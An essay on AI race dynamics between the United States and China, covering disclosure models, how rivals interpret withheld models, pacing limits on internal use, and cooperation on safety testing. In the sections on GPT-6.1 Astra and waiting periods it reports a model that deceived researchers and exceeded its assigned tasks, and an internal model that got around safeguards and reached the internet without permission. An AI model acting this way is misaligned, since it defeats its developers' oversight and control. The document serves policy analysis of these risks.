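Patell and Guest model doubts about intentions by adapting a signalling game in which one state privately knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that η is the same for both states and that both know it. As a rough illustration, their formula implies that if reassurance about intentions reduced η from 0.9 to 0.5 for both states, a publicly known gap of 0.45 in a race without luck would carry a 10% risk of disaster instead of 50%. Learning each other's capabilities would then do less harm, because losing would matter less.

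### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases that involve events of October 1957. That month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the actual numbers, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

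Khrushchev hoped the Americans would see they were beaten and give way. But he offered no proof, so they had to guess at Soviet capabilities, and a state that thinks it is probably behind takes risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about those capabilities might have prevented the American buildup. Albert Einstein similarly said he would have done nothing to help the American effort to build an atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

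The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. After the launch he pushed the delayed Vanguard project forward. An American attempt failed in December, but the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958, four months after Sputnik. The public evidence showed that the gap was small, and the race sped up.

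These two cases illustrate the model but would be poor tests of it. Both involved the same two governments at the same time, so it is hard to tell which event caused which American decision. The evidence is mostly about speed and numbers of missiles, while the model is about how much safety each side gave up. Sputnik may also have made losing seem worse, which would have sped up the race even if the gap had been wide. States in the model may not know their rival's capabilities, but they cannot be deceived about them, because they know the true range of possibilities.

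Events after 1961 are harder to reconcile with the model. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built over nine-tenths of them after learning that it was ahead. Perhaps the missile programmes had too much momentum by then to stop, or perhaps the fear of being behind was never the main reason for them.

### More rivals, more time and careless losers

The model has only two players, but America and China each have several companies building frontier models, and a government may not control how its own companies compete. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues allow for extra teams. With μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, adding a third team to a race without luck raises the risk from about 49% to about 61%, whether capabilities are private or public. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical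 number of firms, firms keep racing to artificial general intelligence even though they expect success to do them more harm than good.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the loser can cause a disaster too. This is probably more realistic for AI, since thieves could steal a second-placed model, or its developers could lose control of it. In this version of the model, each state alone bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take less care. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56% in a race without luck where neither state knows its own or its rival's capability (still with μ = 1.44).

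The prediction that a wide gap is safe depends on the laggard giving up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A government that shows a bitter enemy how far behind the enemy is may therefore prompt it to take the risk that the disclosure was meant to prevent.

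In these models, more safety always reduces performance, and at a constant rate. If some precautions also make an AI more useful, a state will take them even in a close race, and the models will overstate how much competition reduces safety. The models also leave out the option to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets each of two states either race or pause. The better choice depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI and the uncertainty of the technology.

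The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues leaves out time, which may be its most important omission for disclosure. Capability is fixed and each state chooses its safety level once, so neither can respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If both firms keep to the pace of safety research, neither takes any risk, but each may be tempted to pull ahead.

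In one version of this race, new models stay hidden until their developers deploy them. If safety research advances at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Whatever the length of this delay, the firms race when the danger of disaster is low and can hold back when it is very high. Between those extremes, they can keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the firm. They study firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

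Learning that a rival is close can make a race more dangerous or safer, depending on whether each side can respond to the other. It gives each side a reason to cut corners if they have only one choice to make. When the race continues and both can respond, being close and visible makes restraint possible, because neither can get far ahead before the other reacts. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer continuous monitoring to a single announcement, which reveals the current gap but doesn't show whether the rival will be able to detect cheating next month.

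### What automated research would do to decisiveness

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and it may be impossible to measure before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident scientists and officials sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more while giving less weight to safety. That fits a rise in decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have had much the same effect.

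The best argument that automated research makes the race more decisive is that it could widen any lead before the finish, including one that a state gained by cutting corners early. In the formula for winning, doubling every lead has the same effect as doubling *m*. As an invented example, suppose *m* starts at 3, so that a lead of 0.1 gives a 57% chance of victory. That chance rises to 65% if leads double once before the finish, and to 77% if they double twice. Two doublings have the same effect as raising *m* from 3 to 12, which is well past the crossing point in the published example.

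Several things could work the other way. Ideas leak, and a laggard can study a leader's released models. Automated researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop a lead in software from growing. Many AI researchers trying different approaches might also make it harder to predict who will find the next important method, so luck would matter more. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading laboratories regularly published results on capabilities while still investing heavily in safety, which close rivals would not do in a race without luck. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment in 2026 suggest that at least one laboratory now sees more to lose from openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warned against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

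States act on how decisive they believe a small lead would be, and disclosure can change that belief. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration gave a rival some idea of the gap, but it was also evidence that small leads might soon matter more. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can raise risk in this way, and their reasoning also applies to accurate reports. If the gap is wide, a race in which leads matter more may be safer, because a reckless laggard is less likely to win by luck. But if the gap is narrow, a report meant to show how seriously a government takes the danger would give both sides more reason to cut corners.

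## Why holding a model back for testing can look like hiding it

A developer can keep a finished model in house until its testers are satisfied, instead of publishing a report that shows its progress. Rivals often hear about this too. During the release delay, the time between a developer having a working model and outsiders being able to use it, a rival government has little evidence. It knows only that a strong model exists, that the developer's staff may be using it, and that outsiders can't.

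To a rival state, a model withheld for careful testing would look the same as one being hoarded, meaning kept back so that only its developer or the developer's government can use it. A model withheld because it turned out too unreliable to sell would also look similar. Releasing the model would let foreign experts check what it can do, but a developer that is still testing can't release it yet.

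### How much suspicion a delay should cause

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is hoarding a model and a 70% chance that it is being careful. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores delays caused by technical failure.) The rival also expects a hoarder to delay a release without explanation 80% of the time, and a careful developer 50% of the time. Out of 100 such developers, 24 of the 30 hoarders and 35 of the 70 careful ones would delay. Hoarders would account for 24 of the 59 delays, so an unexplained delay would raise the rival's estimate of the chance of hoarding from 30% to about 41%.

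If the developer had announced a rule beforehand that every model of that strength waits the same number of days, hoarders and careful developers would delay equally often. The rival would learn nothing from the delay, and its belief that the developer was hoarding would stay at 30%. Outside testers could lower that figure. If they would confirm the stated reason for 20% of hoarders and 90% of careful developers, 6 of 30 hoarders and 63 of 70 careful developers would pass, and the rival's belief that a developer who passed was hoarding would fall to about 9%.

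| What the rival learns | Chance if hoarding | Chance if careful | Belief in hoarding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay without explanation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 41% |
| A delay under a rule announced beforehand | Equal | Equal | 30% |
| A delay under the rule, and testers confirm the reason | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9% |
| A delay under the rule, but testers don't confirm the reason | 0.8 | 0.1 | 77% |

A careful developer might hesitate to invite testers, as the last row shows. Testers would fail to confirm one careful developer in ten's reason for holding its model back, and that developer would then look far worse than if it had kept quiet. Turning testers away could look just as bad, as Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors did before the 2003 war.

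The result also depends on whether the rival trusts the testers. If it thinks a hoarder could find testers willing to confirm its story half the time, confirmation lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of hoarding only to 19%. A more hostile rival, which starts out 70% sure of hoarding, would still put the chance at 34% with the rule in place and confirmation from testers it trusts.

### Claude Mythos Preview

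Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a 24-hour internal review just beforehand, the company's first before wide internal use of a model. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. It published the card on April 7, so staff had the model for six weeks before the formal announcement. The public already knew the name from a leak in March, according to the website mythos.one.

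Anthropic restricted the model largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the public document that sets its capability thresholds, did not require the restriction. Anthropic made the decision for this one model after seeing what it could do, so a rival couldn't have predicted the restriction from a published rule.

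Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the first users as eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The eleven are all American, and Anthropic's terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Outside testers, some from government organisations, also examined the model.

Much of what Anthropic did fits badly with hoarding. It published more than 200 pages about the model it held back and committed up to $100 million in credits for other organisations to use it. Nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure.

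The same release also gave suspicious observers some evidence. Working with the US government, Anthropic offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers another version, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. That month Washington also cut off foreign access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The company had limited access as a temporary precaution, but now a government was deciding which countries could use the model.

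American officials had already linked the model to the race with China. In April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about its cyber risks, which supported Anthropic's stated reason for restricting it. But days later, on April 14, Bessent told an audience in Washington that Mythos was "a step function change in abilities" and that such jumps make it "very difficult to catch up". The Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reported that he expected the model to keep America ahead of China, though he put the American lead at only three to six months. Anyone in Beijing who suspected that the restriction was also meant to protect that lead could now cite a US cabinet member's remarks.

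However, the theory that Washington was hoarding Mythos is hard to reconcile with how it treated Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a threat to the American supply chain earlier in the year, and Anthropic was in court fighting a ban on government use of its technology. A government that wanted to keep the model for itself would be unlikely to ban its own agencies from using it.

In August, Bloomberg reported Chinese officials' best-documented complaints, which concern a possible offensive weapon and China's lack of access for ordinary purposes. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that Beijing was preparing countermeasures, including sanctions on American developers, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but had no immediate plan to use them. White House spokesperson Liz Huston responded that the administration was committed to innovation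 that would expand America's lead, which probably didn't reassure Beijing.

None of this shows that any Chinese official saw the safety testing as a pretext, and there is no public evidence that China's government, or any other, saw the Mythos delay as concealment. Their complaint about access would stand even if they believed everything Anthropic had written about safety, so better proof of Anthropic's motives wouldn't have answered it.

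In *China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos*, Clark (2026) posted a machine translation of an essay by a Chinese researcher who had read Anthropic's own account of the model and feared that China was falling behind. The essay compared China to people "sharpening swords" while the other side rolls out a Gatling gun. A machine translation on a mailing list is weak evidence of Chinese opinion, but the essay fits the official complaints.

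A rival could also take the delay itself as a sign of a lead. In the race models, more capable states choose more safety. Under Anthropic's revised policy on catastrophic risk, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." The Mythos restriction didn't come from that policy, but a foreign analyst who has read the policy could reasonably conclude from a future delay that Anthropic thinks it is well ahead.

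### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that stay inside

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

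A model that deceives its developer is both unsafe and faulty, so caution and technical failure are hard to separate here. The explanation is more believable because it is embarrassing, and a developer hoarding the model could have chosen a more flattering excuse. But a rival that believes the explanation has a new reason to worry about safety, because it has learned that OpenAI trained a deceptive model and came within weeks of the planned launch.

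Cancelling a release doesn't delete a model either. According to Gangwar, people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve greatly on its predecessor, especially at handling tasks without human help, an ability that would be useful for automated AI research. An outsider couldn't tell from the cancellation alone whether OpenAI had stopped using the model, was retraining it, or was using it to help develop the next one. It is unclear whether any foreign government saw the decision as concealment.

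By late November, outsiders had good reason to think that withholding models was normal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It was already public that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

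Many employees no longer believed their companies could release such models safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

The worked example treats care and hoarding as alternatives, but a company that permanently kept its best models internal out of sincere concern for safety would still have sole use of them. A rival could be certain of the company's motives and still fear the result. Keeping the models internal might not make the company much safer, either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

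### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

If a rival state fears internal use of a model, limiting that use should reassure it more than delaying sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a limit on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). Its five principles for frontier AI legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

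Under the proposed law, a developer with a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that safety and security teams may use the model during that time, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

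Critics thought the wait was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that Anthropic would be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of models, and that each 14-day wait would halt all progress. Even then, the waits would delay that outcome by only 84 days. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do.

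*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting before using new models would delay superintelligence. It estimates a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The effect is small because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

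These estimates also help show how much restraint a wait would demonstrate. According to Parekh, Amodei said the American lead over China was rarely more than six to twelve months. A company racing for dominance could lose the 37 days estimated for a 14-day wait and stay comfortably ahead, so that wait is weak evidence that it isn't racing. It would be much less willing to give up the 126 days estimated for a 60-day wait, which is between a third and two-thirds of the lead. The longer wait would therefore be better evidence of restraint, provided the rival could tell that it was real. The same loss explains why a company would want its competitors to be bound too.

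At the same time, Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reported that the extra time helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Amodei said that no security incident lay behind the delay. By contrast, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI attributed its own training delay in September to an internal model that had got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

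Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. After the 14-day wait, Anthropic's researchers may use a new frontier model to help build its successor, while the public has to wait until the pause ends. Each step has a sensible safety reason, but together they would give the developer a period when only it can use the model, which is what a rival worried about hoarding expects to see.

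### Could a rival tell that internal use had stopped?

A rival state almost certainly couldn't tell from outside whether a company holding back a model was only testing it. Safety and security teams may use the model from the first day, so it would be running on the company's computers the whole time it was held back. Satellite images and records of a data centre's electricity use wouldn't distinguish a permitted experiment from a forbidden one. A rival might look for slower progress in the next generation of models, but that evidence would come months late, and a chip shortage could cause the same slowdown.

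Even an on-site inspector would face difficult judgements. Software that helps a safety team run experiments faster may help a capabilities team just as much. The start of the wait is also unclear. Anthropic's 14 days begin after it has trained a model that advances the frontier, but developers save many versions of a model during training. Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24. A company that wanted to avoid the wait could use an early version, or improve its models in steps small enough that none counted as an advance.

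To check compliance, someone would need to see which teams had access to the model and what they asked it to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recommended giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each company. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for its competitors.

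Evaluators can check only what they know about. Brundage warns that a laboratory could deceive auditors by choosing which model to show them, and proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose this kind of deception. A reward might work well to help enforce a waiting period, because many employees would notice if a new model started helping them with forbidden work. Brundage acknowledges that the scheme would need careful design to avoid rewarding people for inventing violations or giving away technical secrets.

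Beijing would also have to trust the evaluators, and the companies' stated aims won't make that easier. In the September essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His plan also keeps American export controls on China. A Chinese official could accept an evaluator's report that Anthropic had kept to its 14 days and still see the wait as part of a strategy for staying ahead.

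### Making delays easier to interpret

Setting the rules for delays in advance is probably the easiest improvement. None of the delays in 2026 followed a public timetable that applied equally to every developer. The rules would have to cover when a delay ends as well as when it starts, because a company that can extend a delay whenever it likes brings back the original ambiguity. Anthropic has already warned that its January date could slip if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A published list of the tests it must pass first would make such an extension look less suspicious.

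Developers could also give notice that a withheld model exists. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, rather than only at release. If regulators published just the dates of these assessments, rivals would no longer have to learn of such models from leaks. But notice would have drawbacks. For Mythos Preview, it would have come on or around February 24, six weeks before Anthropic announced its programme to help defenders, and it would have told every competitor when Anthropic had made an advance. A notice could omit the model's capabilities and give only the dates when internal use began and when the developer would next decide on release. It would still reveal that the developer had something worth withholding.

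A stricter limit on internal use would tie it to public access. While a company withheld a model from the public on safety grounds, its capabilities researchers couldn't use it either, though its safety and security teams could. The company would then gain much less from prolonging a delay, so it would have less reason to pretend it was still testing. The limit would burden the most careful developers most, because they would hold their models back longest. Few companies would accept it unless their competitors had to as well.

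American officials may soon have to interpret a delayed Chinese release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, expected China to have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026. In a related discussion, ChinaTalk predicted that China would restrict the model much as Anthropic restricted Mythos, but with the state running the programme and giving ministries and state-owned companies access first. Washington would then see a powerful model that only the Chinese state and its chosen companies could use. That would be better evidence of hoarding than Beijing had in April. China already tests models' content before release, so an existing rule would account for part of any delay. ChinaTalk's guests were unsure whether those tests could be extended to hacking, the ability that would worry Washington most.

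## When helping a rival make its AI safer also makes it stronger

A government worried about a rival's half-tested model could offer to help test it, or show the rival's engineers how to stop a model from misbehaving. If the help worked, the rival would be less likely to cause an accident, but it might also end up with a better model.

### Why safety and capability overlap

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the first model. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow instructions, which did much to turn raw language models into products people would pay for. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists RLHF among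 the safety techniques with "capability externalities", meaning they improve performance as well as safety.

Reliability also makes an AI agent both safer and more valuable to a bank or an army. Nobody can leave an agent alone with a day's work if it invents facts or ignores its limits.

Good tests also show developers which failures to fix and whether a fix worked. Testers need to bring out a model's best performance, or they will underestimate the danger. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now include this in their standing instructions.

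Some measures of safety track general ability more closely than others, though. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability and training compute, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern among models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, models judged which records of AI agents' actions were unsafe. Models with more general knowledge did better overall (a rank correlation of 0.71) but were hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16). They also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

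Newer models show a similar gap. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than would be expected from general gains in ability.

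These studies mostly test whether more capable models are safer. A government deciding whether to help a rival needs to know how much more capable a model becomes when its developer adopts a particular safety method. A correlation between capability and safety across models can't show that, but it does suggest which methods to look at. If a method improves safety scores that general capability barely affects, it is less likely to work simply by making the model more capable.

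### The cost of withholding help

The case for helping is that a rival's AI accident could harm everyone. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the United States should compete hard with China but cooperate on catastrophic risks, because AI is likely to pose such risks to people everywhere and Washington can't hold back China's computing power indefinitely. On this view, refusing to help leaves a powerful rival with weaker safeguards.

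Suppose help would cut the chance of a catastrophic accident in the rival's project from 10% to 6%, but raise the rival's chance of winning the race from 30% to 33%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two effects as separate. Helping is then worthwhile unless the helper thinks losing the race would be more than a third worse than the accident. If the help cut the accident risk only to 9%, it would be worthwhile only if the helper thought losing would be less than a third as bad as the accident.

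The smaller benefit is more likely if the rival keeps racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, which is far less useful to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when the results are bad. If competition doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it. A developer with better safeguards may also deploy its models sooner.

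American companies have used China's safety record to argue for a wider lead. In May 2026, Anthropic warned in a paper that a close race would erode safety standards. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic noted that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. It also cited a US government finding that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used common methods of getting past safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and a company may run tests without publishing them. But if the figures are even roughly right, Chinese developers could make their models much safer, which is also a reason to help them.

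### Four risks and four areas of research

Whether help is too risky depends on what kind it is. Bucknall and 21 co-authors consider four ways in which cooperation on safety research could hurt a state. It could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, including in the rival's laboratories. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, which researchers need to study to estimate the danger from AI hacking. And it could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

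The table gives their ratings for four areas of research.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
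| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification researchers look for ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Bucknall and colleagues consider this work well suited to cooperation because it mostly confirms claims instead of improving models, and the parties can limit checks to properties they all already know about. The main dangers are that inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or that one side builds a way to fake compliance into the tools. Developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws would reduce the second danger.

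Protocols are written procedures and standards, including safety frameworks, definitions of an AI incident, and rules for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They get the best ratings because they record what everyone already knows. The main risk is political, since states and companies have long tried to shape international standards to suit themselves.

Shared infrastructure for safety research, meaning computers and software, is riskier because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips that can run safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, though partners sharing it are more likely to notice. General testing software carries less risk, and Britain and Singapore have already made theirs available to other countries.

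Evaluations, the fourth area, have been a main focus of government work on AI safety. Joint testing can require secret knowledge about weapons or hacking, and the methods for drawing out a model's full abilities may help a rival improve its own model. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on evaluations or infrastructure. They suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

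The ratings are judgements by 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might, for example, worry more about backdoors in Western software. The assessment also leaves out how much cooperation would help in each area. This omission matters most for protocols, which are safe to share largely because the rival already knows what is in them. Sharing a protocol can't give the rival a technique it lacks, though it could still prevent accidents if it prompted the rival to do something it knew about but had neglected.

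### A shared test protocol and shared test questions

Suppose two governments want to make sure that each tests its models for hacking ability before release. They could agree on a protocol, which might require testers who don't answer to the product team, a version of the model without its trained refusals, a minimum number of days of testing, and new tests after every major update. A competent developer would learn almost nothing from the protocol about how to build a better hacking model.

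They could instead share the test itself. A realistic task might contain a piece of software with a serious flaw, instructions for running the model, and a program that checks whether the model broke in. If some systems are still unpatched, the rival could use the flaw to attack them. Even if everyone has patched it, the rival can use the task for training, because developers improve models by giving them large numbers of problems that a computer can grade automatically. A few hundred good hacking tasks would be useful for training a model to hack. Once a model had trained on them, neither government could learn much from its score about how it handled new tasks.

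The protocol has the opposite weakness, because a developer could follow every step with easy tasks and report that its model was harmless. To guard against this, each side could write its own tasks and tell the other only how long human experts took to solve them. The times would show whether the test was hard without revealing how to pass it, although they would also give some clue about which abilities the testers worried about. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation.

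The United States and China could therefore begin their planned exchange of testing practices by sharing their procedures and how difficult their tests are, without sharing the tasks themselves.

### A pact that strengthens the rival on purpose

Bucknall and colleagues treat strengthening a rival as a risk of cooperation, while Stafford and Trager (2022) propose using it as an incentive in *The IAEA Solution*. Under their pact, the leader in a technology race would share some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard would give up one line of development. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

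In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and may lead to a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that hurts both states. Any discovery by the leading state could be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner and does lasting harm to the loser. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, and are worth more to a state that has them to itself.

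Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing. The laggard saves the cost of research and gets technology that the leader has already tested, while the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

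In the example that Stafford and Trager plot, research produces a discovery in 40% of periods, and one discovery in ten is the transformative one. A leader researching alone would therefore need 25 periods on average to reach it. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if both have it. The outcome depends on how many discoveries separate them:

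- With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- With a gap of two, both states prefer the pact.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. It would probably win anyway, and each discovery it hands over loses half its value to the leader.

The pact requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small only when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the stakes are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If they are worth too much, no gap makes the pact possible. Lowering the stakes can also make the pact impossible. When the harm from losing in the example falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to give something up to avoid one.

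The pact holds because the laggard could start racing again. If the leader paid in money instead of technology, it would keep all its discoveries, and the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that saw this coming would start racing before it was too late. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier, so the two might never reach a deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. That gives the leader a reason to keep sharing, but it also means the leader has to accept a dangerous rival if it wants the pact to last.

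Some versions of the pact can work without full monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but this may not be worthwhile if transformative AI is far off or failures are likely. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares them one at a time on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that makes no new discoveries may eventually have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

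Applying the pact to the United States and China would be much harder. Stafford and Trager don't try to measure a "unit" of AI knowledge, though they suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. The laggard would also have to let its rival reach transformative AI first, which is the outcome that racing states fear. And automated AI research could make the gap jump from two units to five before the next scheduled transfer, leaving the leader with little reason to make it.

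The nuclear bargain that the title refers to also had mixed results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But Stafford and Trager cite research suggesting that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although signing the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

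### What the United States told Moscow about its nuclear locks

The closest precedent for sharing safety technology alone is the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), report that the United States shared basic designs. They say this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

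Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the warhead, so explaining a lock could reveal how the weapon worked. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused for that reason.

Russia received a different kind of help in the same decade. After the Soviet collapse, the United States feared that thieves would steal Russian warheads, so it paid for armoured blankets, safer railway wagons and secure storage containers. A 1994 agreement also let the two countries' weapons scientists exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure. Both governments kept their warhead designs secret, and Russia kept Americans out of many of its storage sites. Most of this help protected the warhead from the outside, so neither country had to reveal its designs.

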